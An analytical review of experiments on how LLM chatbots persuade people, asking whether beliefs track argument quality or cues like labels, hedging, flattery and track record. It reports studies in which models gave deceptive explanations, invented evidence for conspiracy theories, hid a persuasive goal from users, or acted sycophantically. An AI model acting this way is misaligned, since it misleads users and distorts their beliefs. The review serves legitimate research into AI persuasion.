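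In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw its explanation. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutrally worded explanation than when it gave only a prediction, but they were no more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong.

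These people may still have been responding to good arguments. A student who studies for several hours a week, has never failed a class and hopes to go to university will probably pass, but some students like this fail. Explaining why one of those who failed was likely to pass means giving a good argument for a false conclusion. So comparing right predictions with wrong ones is not a way to compare good arguments with bad ones.

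### Explanations that do not support the verdict

Danry and colleagues came closer to the sharper test by classifying explanations by whether the verdict followed from them. They showed 589 people 20 news headlines each. Participants rated each headline from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), saw an AI's verdict on it, and could then revise their rating. Of the participants, 289 saw only the verdict, "This is true" or "This is false", and the other 300 also saw a short explanation. About half of the verdicts were wrong. GPT-3, an early language model, had written two explanations for each of 28 headlines, one defending the right verdict and one defending the wrong one.

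A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and an explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation by a further 0.72. In both cases, the verdict alone produced about 70% of the combined effect. A smaller share of the effect remained when researchers replaced conversations with hints or banned facts from them, perhaps because a sentence or two of explanation adds less than a conversation does.

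The researchers judged validity by breaking each explanation into premises and a conclusion and asking whether the premises, if true, would guarantee the conclusion. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The AI defended it by describing a bus tour for a campaign with a different name. Even if the tour were real, it would not follow that Planned Parenthood had announced the event.

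In an earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), people who saw explanations believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the AI's defence of the headline was invalid (*p* = 0.02). One sentence in the paper describes this as an increase, but the negative coefficient and the heading above it both indicate a fall. The result suggests that people did not accept explanations merely because the AI gave them.

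The result for true headlines fits poorly with the idea that people detected the bad reasoning. The deceptive AI argued that these headlines were false, so anyone who saw through an invalid explanation should have kept believing the headline. The estimate is again negative, at −0.31, though not statistically significant. If the researchers coded both estimates the same way, invalid explanations went with lower belief whether the AI was defending the headline or attacking it.

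The result could arise from the choice of headlines. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations belonged to different headlines. Roughly half of the 28 headlines were false, and roughly half of the deceptive explanations were invalid, so the comparison for false headlines may be between about seven headlines and seven others. The seven with invalid explanations may have been harder to believe anyway. The analysis also treats every rating as independent, which makes the result look more certain than so few headlines allow.

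Strict validity is also a poor measure of an explanation's quality. GPT-3's defense of a headline about the news channel Newsmax planning to expand by building on support for Trump was that the channel backed him and had hired his former campaign manager. These facts don't guarantee that Newsmax was planning to expand, but they make the headline somewhat more plausible. The bus tour gives much less support.

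The factual labels were not always reliable either. A separate group of participants rated trivia, and the researchers' example of a true statement is that the black box in a plane is black. They label the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so people who believed the "deceptive" AI were right. This does not affect the results for headlines, but it shows that a test of sensitivity to truth can count correct beliefs as errors.

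### Arguing for and against the same theory

Thomas Costello, who led *Just the Facts*, has since tested whether an AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, which all of them rated between 25 and 75 out of 100. GPT-4o then argued for or against the theory, and participants who heard the case for it later received a correction.

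The first of the three studies used a version of the model without its usual safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence. The second used the ordinary model. In the third, the researchers told the ordinary model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued for. Another AI with web search scored the accuracy of the model's factual claims from 0 to 100.

| Study | Participants | Rise after the case for (points) | Fall after the case against (points) | Accuracy of the case for | Accuracy of the case against |
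|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no safeguards | 1,092 | 13.7 | 12.1 | 70 | 79 |
| 2: ordinary model | 814 | 11.9 | 12.9 | 77 | 89 |
| 3: accurate claims only | 818 | 4.8 | 11.2 | 90 | 91 |

In the first two studies, the AI was about as persuasive when arguing for the theories as when arguing against them. Most of the theories were presumably false, but the claims on the two sides differed much less in accuracy than the conclusions did. In Study 1, about 20% of the claims for the theories scored below 40 for accuracy, compared with 10% of the claims against them. The similar persuasiveness therefore does not necessarily show that people ignore the quality of arguments.

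The false claims could also have been strong evidence if true. One participant in Study 1 was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The AI described classified documents and laboratory tests that had found barium, aluminium and strontium in the air, and the participant's belief rose from 49 to 99. Government documents describing such a programme would be an excellent reason to believe in it. The participant may have judged correctly what the documents would prove and been wrong only in accepting that they existed.

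The balance between the two directions is also less exact than it looks, because every group was exposed to persuasion. If ratings would have fallen by 1 point without it, the true effects in Study 1 were 14.7 points up and 11.1 points down. The averages also hide the fact that arguments for a theory produced more of the modest changes, while large changes came more often from arguments against it. In Study 1, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it.

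Telling the AI to be accurate reduced the upward effect to 4.8 points and left the downward effect at 11.2, a gap too large for a drift of a point or so to explain. However, part of the reduction occurred because the AI did not really argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to. Often it began by supporting the theory but ended up arguing against it as it presented accurate facts. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations.

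These figures allow an estimate for the other 85%. If *x* is their average rise, then

0.854*x* − 0.146 × 14.4 = 4.83,

which makes *x* about 8 points. Costello and colleagues describe the effect in these conversations as 67% smaller than in Study 2 and 58% smaller than in Study 1. But 8 points is about 67% of the Study 2 effect and 59% of the Study 1 effect, so the percentages are presumably the shares that remained. Nearly half of the drop from 11.9 points to 4.8 would then be due to the AI abandoning its side, and the rest to weaker persuasion when it did argue.

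The case for the theories became less persuasive as its claims became more accurate, so a preference for accuracy can't explain the drop. A more plausible explanation is that the available true facts support a false theory less well than invented ones do, and that people noticed the weaker support. If so, they responded to how well the premises would support the theory if true, but not to whether the premises were true, which they could not check. However, the instruction may also have made the AI sound less certain, and the researchers did not randomly assign people between studies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the argument.

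Costello and colleagues suggest that the remaining 8 points arose because the AI misled people with true statements, by picking out suggestive facts, omitting their context or placing them side by side to imply something false. In the most accurate quarter of conversations where the AI argued for a theory, belief still rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three studies. An argument of this kind can have no false premises and still be weak because of what it leaves out. Participants could discover the omission only if they already knew the missing information or looked it up.

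### People who could have known better

The billiard-ball experiments bear more directly on this because some participants knew enough to resist. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues pooled, true answers had a clear advantage only among people who started out confident. Chatbots made false statements in 94% of conversations when they defended a wrong answer, compared with 7% when they defended a right one.

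Almost all of the advantage came from people who had been right to begin with. The chatbots talked an estimated 82% of them out of their answer when they were 50% confident, but only 60% when they were 90% confident. Among people who had been wrong, the share fell only from 83% to 77%. General stubbornness can't explain this, because confident people who were wrong gave way nearly as readily as hesitant ones. Chatbots abandoning bad positions can't fully explain it either, because the pattern became somewhat stronger when the researchers excluded conversations in which the chatbot had given in.

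The most likely explanation is that confident people who were right knew something useful, but they may not have used it to examine the argument. Someone who clearly remembers from a physics lesson that a hammer and a feather fall at the same rate in a vacuum can dismiss an argument to the contrary without finding the mistake in it. In that case, the truth advantage would measure how strongly people already held their beliefs, not how well they judged the chatbot's reasoning.

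The arguer's skill also matters. In the fourth experiment, participants who played the adviser succeeded 65% of the time when defending a true answer and 33% when defending a false one, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. The gap between true and false answers was smaller for GPT-5, though not reliably so. A smaller gap would make sense, since a fluent model can probably argue better for a wrong answer than most people can.

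### What it means to miss a flaw

People who accept a bad argument as readily as a good one may still be basing their beliefs on the argument they were given. For example, if the chatbot gives Ruth too high a figure for the bumps on a billiard ball, she may reason from it exactly as she would have from the right one. An experiment that compared the two figures would then find no difference.

An invalid step is a better way to spoil an argument, because Ruth can find the flaw without outside knowledge. But if she doesn't notice that the chatbot has compared Everest with the width of the ball, she may think the figures support "smoother" and believe it for that reason. On Ye's account, her belief would still be based on the argument. So a flaw that makes no difference to what people believe is informative only about those who would have noticed it if they had been following the argument.

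A cleaner experiment would vary both the flaw and people's ability to detect it. Everyone would see the same figures and conclusion, in messages of equal length and polish. One version would compare Everest with the bumps on the ball, and the other would compare it with the ball's width. Beforehand, half of the participants would have a short lesson, using unrelated examples, on spotting irrelevant comparisons, and the other half would have an equally long lesson on something else. The lessons should be assigned at random because people who are naturally good at finding flaws may also know more physics. Danry and colleagues measured a related ability with questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. They found no clear sign that this ability protected people from deceptive explanations in general, but they do not report whether it made people more sensitive to invalid ones.

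Suppose that 40% of people without the relevant lesson change their answer after the sound version and 39% after the flawed one, compared with 42% and 22% of people with the lesson. By the same calculation as for the hints, at least 20 of every 42 people whom the sound version persuaded after the lesson would have resisted the flawed one. Those 20 were not responding merely to the presence of figures, since both versions contained them. People without the lesson might also have been judging the argument, but less skilfully, or they might have been taking the chatbot's word, and the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. The lesson might also make people read more critically than usual, so the result would show what they can do but not necessarily what they do when chatting with an AI at home.

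Even if Ruth notices the bad comparison, she might reject the conclusion because she decides that the chatbot is incompetent and stops taking its word. Her belief would then depend on the quality of the argument, but only because she used the argument to judge the chatbot. To check for this, the experimenters could have the same chatbot give a one-line answer to a second physics question. If people who saw the flawed version were less willing to accept that answer too, lost trust could explain at least part of the difference. If they accepted it as readily as everyone else, they more likely rejected "smoother" because they saw that the argument did not support it.

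## Experiments that keep the arguments and change the cues

Researchers can keep the arguments the same and change who seems to be giving them, in what tone, or with what record of being right. If the two versions change people's beliefs by different amounts, the cue made a difference to some of them. If the amounts are the same, people may have been responding to the arguments or to another cue that both versions shared.

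### An AI, an expert or a student

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o talk with 955 people and argue against a belief each had described. The belief was a conspiracy theory for 506 of them and another claim that experts reject, such as pseudoscience, for the rest. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert", and varied whether the model wrote in a neutral or a human-like style. Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other claims, and neither the label nor the style made a detectable difference.

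The researchers report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of a model without label and style over one with them. This is less overwhelming than it sounds, because the larger model has six extra terms, for label, style and their interactions. If each counts equally, the evidence against any one of them is a factor of about nine, since six nines multiplied together make roughly 531,000. A margin of error is easier to interpret. The margin for the type of belief is about 2.4 points, and the label's should be similar, since the design treats the two factors alike. With a *p*-value above 0.25, the label's effect can hardly have been larger than about 4 points in either direction.

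In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) adapted this design for conspiracy theories about COVID-19 and got a different result. Their 554 British and American participants all had negative attitudes to the vaccine. Claude Sonnet 4 argued with them for three rounds, either openly as an AI or posing as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Belief fell by 7.1 points when the chatbot was presented as an AI and by 12.9 points when it was presented as a human, a difference of 5.9 points (95% interval 2.6 to 9.2). Belief rose by 0.8 points in a control group that chatted about the fire department.

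Part of this difference may come from how the researchers selected participants. They excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which the reported statistics imply was about a third of the human-label group. Those who remained may have been more trusting in general. Suppose that the 87 would have responded like the people who knew they were talking to an AI. The average fall in the whole human-label group would then be

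(182 × 12.9 + 87 × 7.1) / 269 ≈ 11.0 points,

and the label's effect would shrink from about 6 points to 4. That is roughly the largest effect that the data of Boissin and colleagues allow, so the two studies may disagree less than their headlines suggest.

The labels also differed. "Expert" suggests that the partner is competent as well as human, and these two cues could have had opposite effects that cancelled out. A student has no such authority, but participants rated the supposed humans as more neutral than the AI, and higher neutrality ratings were associated with larger changes in belief. However, participants gave these ratings after the conversation, and they may have rated a partner as neutral because they had come to agree with it.

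Boissin and colleagues' result doesn't establish their conclusion that the AI succeeds through its messages rather than through people's perceptions of its trustworthiness. Someone who would take the word of either an expert or an AI would respond equally to both labels without following any of the evidence. To find out how much trust matters, researchers have to give people a reason to stop trusting the source.

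### Told what the chatbot was for

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot talked with 1,500 British adults, each about one of 60 policy issues. It was instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence and to conceal that goal. The control group received no information about the chatbot. A second group saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend, its method and the order to conceal its goal.

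Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the control group, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the instructions. The researchers could rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points. But the label added almost no information, since 98–99% of people in every group, including the one without a label, said afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot. The result therefore shows that reminding people of something they know has little effect, but not what would happen if they had believed otherwise.

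The instructions cut the effect in half. In *Just the Facts*, announcing the AI's aim made no detectable difference, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a similar loss. The British disclosure was also more damning because it revealed that the campaign wanted its chatbot to hide what it was doing. The researchers disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so it is unclear which of them mattered. Suspicion of political bias also seems to make a model less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that participants in the stronger of two treatment groups were less likely to call the model persuasive, by about 0.3 standard deviations.

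A person who follows an argument closely has reason to give it less weight on learning that it comes from an advocate, so we can't infer that half of the original effect rested on misplaced trust and the other half on the arguments. When an impartial source mentions three considerations and all of them favour a policy, this suggests that most considerations do, but the same three from a campaign's chatbot suggest only that at least three do. The disclosure is therefore undercutting evidence, meaning that it weakens the support the facts give to the conclusion, and even people who based their beliefs on those facts should have been less persuaded.

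The chatbot's software had no information about which group a participant was in, so it could not adjust its case directly. But people who had seen the instructions reported arguing back more in their minds, and they wrote slightly more messages (3.4 on average, compared with 3.0 in the control group). In a live conversation, researchers can hold the chatbot's instructions constant but not its arguments, because the chatbot replies to what people write, and a cue can change what they write. The same problem affects the studies of labels. Boissin and colleagues found that people used a narrower vocabulary when they thought they were writing to an AI.

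### Hedged, neutral and confident answers

Prewritten answers avoid this problem. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, showed 24 such answers to each of 304 Americans, half about factual claims and half about opinions. Participants rated each claim from 0 to 100 before and after reading the AI's answer. A language model had written every answer in a neutral tone and then reworded it with hedges such as "I'm not sure" or markers of certainty such as "undoubtedly". It was instructed not to change the content.

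Beliefs moved towards the AI's position by 10.6 points after hedged answers, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after confident ones. Compared with hedged answers, neutral answers also made people more likely to change sides, but confident answers did not. The researchers compared both tones with the hedged version but not with each other, so the evidence that hedging reduces persuasion is stronger than the evidence that sounding very sure is less persuasive than sounding neutral. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…" made people rely less on an AI's incorrect answers.

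A hedge changes the claim as well as the tone, though. An AI that calls a claim possible asserts less than one that calls it true, even if both mention the same facts. Suppose the chatbot tells Ruth that Everest "might" be about 0.04 mm high on the shrunken Earth. Even if she follows the calculation perfectly, she should be less sure of the conclusion than if the chatbot had given the figure without qualification. The 5-point difference between the hedged and neutral versions could therefore reflect careful reading of a weaker argument. Adding "undoubtedly" to an answer that already states the claim flatly comes closer to changing only the cue, and the shift in that case was, if anything, smaller.

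The experiment also varied detail. Detailed answers contained at least two facts, two citations and two statistics, while the others had one fact, one citation and at most one statistic. Detail increased the shift by an estimated 3.7 points. As in the ablations, the extra facts may have worked either as argument or as a sign of knowledge. Many of the factual claims involved little argument that detail could strengthen. For example, one question was where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place, and readers have to take an answer that names Rio de Janeiro and cites an encyclopedia on trust, however many details it includes.

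### Warmth and personal references

Of these experiments, *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) comes closest to keeping the arguments constant in a live conversation. The researchers invented a city threatened by floods, where experts recommended setting money aside against the risks of a new barrier system. The 407 British participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which drew on the same prewritten list of arguments in every condition to claim that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

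The warm version opened by praising the question and added emojis. The personalised version explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. Participants lost less confidence in the experts than they did with a plain assistant that did neither, by an estimated 7.2 points with warmth alone and 7.1 points with personal references alone. The combination was 11.3 points more persuasive than the sum of these two effects would predict. That made it about 3 points less persuasive than the plain assistant, a difference that could easily be chance.

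Yazan and colleagues suggest that friendliness made the assistant less convincing because people judging a flood budget wanted competence, and praise and emojis made it seem less competent. They also suggest that analogies diluted the case, since a comparison with someone's hobby is irrelevant to floods. If so, the argument people received changed, even though the list behind it was the same. The personalised answers were also about 21 words longer, and the warm and personalised versions were both easier to read than the plain one. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and personal references were no longer significant, but their interaction was.

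The separate effects the study reports are somewhat smaller than those it could reliably detect, and significant estimates of such effects tend to be too large. Participants' decisions also showed no sign of an effect: with every version of the assistant, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Warmth may therefore have changed people's sliding-scale ratings of trust in the experts without changing what they would do. Because the study had no control group, it can't show how much of the change in trust or decisions came from the assistant's arguments.

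### Praise and one-sided facts

Researchers use "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out that the term covers several behaviors, including accepting false claims, siding with the user in a quarrel and failing to question how the user has framed a problem. Most of these change the content of the conversation, so an experiment that makes a chatbot sycophantic usually changes its arguments too.

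*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports three experiments on interpersonal conflicts, with 2,405 participants. A single exchange with a sycophantic AI made participants more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. But according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the AI in the comparison condition was told to be critical but polite, so the two versions gave opposite verdicts. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. The two conditions therefore differed in the reasons participants were given as well as in flattery.

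*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with roughly 3,000 participants, according to Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*. After short conversations with sycophantic chatbots, people held more extreme attitudes and felt more certain of them. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the third experiment tried to separate the effects of presenting one-sided facts from those of validating the user. The one-sided facts were mainly responsible for the extremity and certainty, while the validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

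This is the best evidence so far that praise by itself has little effect on belief. But the chatbot was supporting views people already held, and flattery might work differently when a chatbot is trying to change someone's mind. The chatbots that argued about billiard balls succeeded more often when they flattered people, but the flattery was not assigned at random. The closest thing to a randomized test is the flood experiment, in which the warm assistant praised people's questions and, without the personal references, was less persuasive. However, praising a question is only a mild compliment, and the warm assistant also used emojis, which may have affected the result.

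More recent work shows how hard it is to add praise without changing anything else. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared ordinary versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 with versions whose instructions made them more sycophantic. It rated agreement and flattery separately, and the instructions made both unusually high. An abstract quoted by Human Progress, apparently from the same study, describes 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision. On average, AI advice moved people away from their initial leanings, although the models flattered users and favoured considerations on their side. Flattery evidently doesn't prevent advice from changing minds, but the average doesn't show whether flattery made the advice more persuasive.

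*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested four AI personas, from objective to strongly sycophantic, on standard sets of questions. The objective persona validated the user in 50% of its answers, and the mildly and strongly sycophantic personas each did so in 94%. Those two differed mainly in how readily they accepted users' assumptions. More sycophantic personas were less accurate or less truthful when users pressed them. A persuasion experiment that used such personas would therefore give its flattered participants worse arguments. If it found that flattery had no effect, the flattery could in fact have persuaded people enough to offset the worse arguments.

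### A record of being right

Jones and colleagues varied an adviser's track record, a cue that people usually have good reason to consider. They changed how often the adviser was right about the first four questions and whether participants saw the correct answers. They then measured how many participants accepted the adviser's answer to the fifth question, on which it always disagreed with them.

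| Experiment | Adviser | Correct answers shown | Persuaded by an adviser that was always right | Half right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbot | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Chatbot | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Chatbot | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Chatbot | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | Chatbot | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
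| 4 | Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Levels can't be compared across rows, because participants were only about 20% confident in their own answer to the fifth question in Experiments 1 and 2, which had 123 and 128 participants, and at least 90% confident in the other two. Within each row, a chatbot's record made a large difference when people could see it and no detectable difference when they couldn't. Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, but in Experiment 3 the researchers randomly assigned who saw the correct answers and found the same pattern. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high, and that visible errors lower it more than successes raise it.

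The chatbot may not have argued equally well in every condition, because it could see its earlier conversations with the participant. A chatbot that had defended four falsehoods therefore entered the last conversation with a different history. This history alone seems to have done little harm, since without feedback a never-right chatbot was as persuasive as an always-right one. With feedback, however, participants could confront the chatbot with its mistakes, and it then had to explain those mistakes as well as argue its case.

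The table allows a calculation like the one used for the hints. In Experiment 3, the always-right chatbot with feedback persuaded 67% of people and the never-right one persuaded 21%, so at least (67 − 21)/67, or 69%, of those persuaded by the always-right chatbot would have resisted one with the bad record. An always-right hint persuaded 25%, so at least (67 − 25)/67, or 63%, of the same group would have resisted a hint. These shares add up to 132%, so they must overlap by at least 32%. At least about a third of the people whom the always-right chatbot persuaded therefore needed both the conversation and a better record than the bad one. The figure is rough, with only 39 to 61 people in each condition, but dividing an effect into a part due to argument and a part due to trust can be misleading when some people need both.

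Human advisers in Experiment 4 gained little from a good record, perhaps because of how they explained themselves. The researchers assigned them positions that many of them didn't understand. When defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5, and one told a participant that Everest is less than a mile tall. A participant might learn from the feedback that such an adviser was right and still see that the explanation was poor. The chatbots' messages were also about four times as long. Because the arguments differed in these ways, the comparison between humans and chatbots can't show that people discount an adviser's record because the adviser is human.

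### When a cue is evidence

It is tempting to treat any effect of a cue as a failure of reasoning, but a cue is evidence for a claim whenever people are more likely to encounter it if the claim is true than if it is false. A good record passes this test, as does confidence in a source that hedges when it is likely to be wrong. We can work out how much a record should matter. Suppose that Ruth thinks the probability of "smoother" is 40%, and that an adviser who says "smoother" is right with probability *p*, whichever answer is correct. If she hears no argument, her odds on "smoother" should become

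(0.4 / 0.6) × *p* / (1 − *p*).

If she starts with no idea how accurate the adviser is, she can estimate *p* with a standard rule, which divides the number of right answers plus one by the total number of answers plus two. Four right answers out of four give 5/6, two give 1/2 and none gives 1/6. Her probability for "smoother" then becomes 77%, 40% or 12%, so she should switch only if the adviser got all four right.

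Participants in Experiment 1 were in about this position, since 20% confidence on a scale where 0 is a pure guess corresponds to a 60% chance of being right. Yet 80% of them followed the half-right chatbot and 61% followed the never-right one. Perhaps its arguments persuaded them despite its record, or they may have drawn on earlier experience with chatbots. Someone who remembers chatbots being right nine times out of ten would, after seeing four errors, estimate the chance of a right answer at 9/14, and would give "smoother" about a 55% chance of being correct. Following a chatbot that has just been wrong four times is then defensible even for someone who ignores its arguments.

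Confident people can also have reason to defer to a source. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A participant who knew this would be right to trust a one-line hint from a dependable source over their own answer.

Praise of the listener, by contrast, is not evidence for the claim, because the chatbot might have called Ruth's instinct clever whatever the truth about the Earth. The compliment might even count slightly against the claim, since a chatbot that flatters people may be less accurate, as the sycophantic personas were. Agreement from a chatbot that agrees with everybody is equally worthless as evidence.

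Even when a cue is good evidence, the resulting belief may be based on either the cue or the argument. Ruth might use the chatbot's record to decide whether to take its word for "smoother", or she might use it only to decide whether to accept its figure for Everest, and then work out the rest herself. In the second case her belief is based on the argument, even though she wouldn't have formed it if the record had been bad.

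A question that needs no outside facts could distinguish the two. One of the 30 questions asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-ten size. The answer is day nine, because the starter doubles once more after that. Anyone who follows this reasoning can see that it is right without trusting the adviser. If a bad record still made people much less likely to accept the answer, many of them would presumably have been relying on the adviser's word, or would have stopped listening before the reasoning began.

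### Cues that change how people read

A cue may also matter because it affects how much attention people pay. Designers of health messages refer to readers' own lives to encourage more careful reading. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure seems to have made people more critical. Ballot and colleagues argue that people discussing something important to them may consult the source to judge more accurately, not to avoid the effort of thinking.

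Experimenters could test whether a cue affects how much people rely on the quality of an argument by pairing the cue with sound and flawed versions of the argument. Suppose that without the cue, the sound version persuades 30% of people and the flawed one 20%. If the cue raises these figures to 40% and 30%, it adds 10 percentage points regardless of the argument's quality. If it changes them to 45% and 12%, it has made people better at telling the two versions apart, and more of their beliefs depend on the argument's quality.

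Experiment 3 of Jones and colleagues provides a partial test, since it varied both the adviser's record and whether the adviser gave arguments. With feedback, a good record multiplied the odds of success by about eight in conversations and five for hints, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had planned to compare odds and so report no interaction. In percentage points, a good record raised the success rate by 46 in conversations and 19 for hints, which would suggest that it made people more receptive to arguments, and the measure of confidence shows a barely significant interaction. The record clearly mattered even for hints, which gave people no argument to read more carefully. Wu and colleagues also found no sign that the AI's tone mattered more or less when it gave more facts.

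In Experiment 1, the adviser's last answer was true for some participants and false for others. Jones and colleagues had predicted that a bad record would make people more wary, and so give true answers a larger advantage. But on the measure of confidence, that advantage was 28 points smaller for the never-right chatbot than for the always-right one, and 37 points smaller than for the half-right one. One possible explanation is that people with a consistently bad adviser learn to discount whatever it says, while those with an erratic one have to judge each argument for themselves. However, there were only about 20 people for each combination of record and truth, and true answers had no advantage overall.

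## What conversation transcripts show

Experimenters can tell a chatbot to be warm or forbid it to use facts, but they do not control exactly what it says. It may give one participant eleven statistics and another two, or compliment some people and not others. Researchers can use the transcripts to see which features of the chatbot's messages went with larger changes in belief. They can do this for thousands of conversations and for features that nobody thought to vary. But this is weaker evidence than random assignment provides, because what the chatbot says depends partly on the person it is talking to.

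### Coding a conversation

Jones and colleagues coded the 3,563 conversations from their four experiments for 14 features, such as mathematics or flattery from the persuader and disagreement or probing questions from the participant. Two of the researchers coded a sample by hand, and GPT-5.5 then coded all the conversations.

Cohen's kappa for the two researchers, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53 for flattery, 0.56 for appeals to authority and only 0.36 for misleading statements. GPT-5.5 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Random coding errors tend to make real associations look smaller. But GPT-5.5 read each conversation to the end, and a remark may look more like flattery when the conversation ends in agreement, which would make an association look larger.

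### Compliments and agreement

The researchers examined which features predicted success in conversations where a chatbot defended an answer that the participant had at first rejected. The odds of success, meaning the chance that the chatbot succeeded divided by the chance that it failed, were 1.55 times as high when it flattered the participant. If chatbots won over 70% of people without flattery, this odds ratio would mean that they won over about 78% with it. The ratio rose to 1.83 when the researchers accounted for the other features. It was 2.49 for flattery in the chatbot's opening message, which would mean an increase from 70% to about 85%.

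However, a chatbot may flatter someone because they already agree. The researchers' examples of flattery include "you're spot on!", which is what people say to someone who has just got the point. Suppose Ruth works out halfway through the conversation that the mountains would be tiny, and the chatbot congratulates her. The transcript then contains both flattery and success, but the flattery came after she had changed her mind. The chatbots did flatter people more often when those people had agreed from the start.

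The analysis of opening messages reduces this problem, because the chatbot had seen only one message from the participant. The researchers also accounted for that message's length, whether it was a question or a statement, and whether it disagreed with the chatbot or probed its position. But these features can't capture everything a first message reveals. Ruth might have chosen "rougher" in the survey and then opened by asking whether the Earth could be smoother because it is so big. Another participant might have asked which answer was right. Both messages are short questions that express no disagreement, but Ruth is already leaning towards the chatbot's answer, and her message is more likely to draw a compliment.

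Jones and colleagues say that only random assignment could firmly establish that flattery persuades. The flood experiment did assign warmth at random, and praise and emojis made an assistant, if anything, less persuasive.

### Features that come together

In *Just the Facts*, the AI told a participant that, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the steel in the Twin Towers reached up to 1,000°C. That sentence contains a fact, a precise number and a respected source. If people who read such sentences change their minds more, it is hard to tell from the transcripts which of the three was responsible. Statistical adjustment can help separate them only if some messages contain one feature without the others, and only for features that researchers have coded.

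In the billiard-ball study, two features predicted failure when analysed separately: appeals to authority (odds ratio 0.56) and acknowledging the participant's view, as in "I see why you'd think that, but..." (odds ratio 0.39). Neither remained significant once the analysis included the other features and the participant's disagreement and probing, probably because chatbots acknowledge objections and cite experts when someone is resisting them. If so, these strategies may not themselves make persuasion less likely.

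### Evidence, rapport and an estimate that is too large

*Just the Facts* also tried to determine whether the AI's instructions affected its persuasiveness by changing what it said. A mediator is something that a treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome. If forbidding facts makes the AI offer less evidence, and less evidence makes it less persuasive, then the amount of evidence is a mediator.

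GPT-4o rated the AI's first message to each participant on 16 strategies, from offering alternative explanations to telling stories. The researchers combined strategies that tended to occur together into five groups. They estimated how much each set of instructions changed the use of each group of strategies, using data from 659 participants in four of the arms (Baseline, No Facts, facts-only and Concise). They also estimated how strongly the use of each group was associated with belief change among people whose AI had the same instructions. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of the instructions' effect on belief change that supposedly passed through that group of strategies.

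| Strategies in the AI's first message | Extra fall in belief, in points, per standard deviation of use (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Rebutting the participant's claims with evidence and logic | 4.85 (2.29 to 7.25) |
| Citing sources and experts | 3.24 (1.39 to 5.20) |
| Building rapport | −0.11 (−2.19 to 1.86) |
| Stories, metaphors and examples | −1.09 (−2.85 to 0.78) |
| Harms of the belief and empathy for others | −0.83 (−2.61 to 0.92) |

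The abstract of the earlier version of *Just the Facts* called reasoning-based tactics "the sole significant mediator of belief change". In the newer version, citing sources and experts also predicts belief change, and the analysis can't establish whether it matters less than rebuttal. This affects what the result suggests about whether persuaded beliefs are based on the arguments, because someone who gives up a theory because structural engineers reject it is partly taking the engineers' word for it, even if they aren't taking the AI's.

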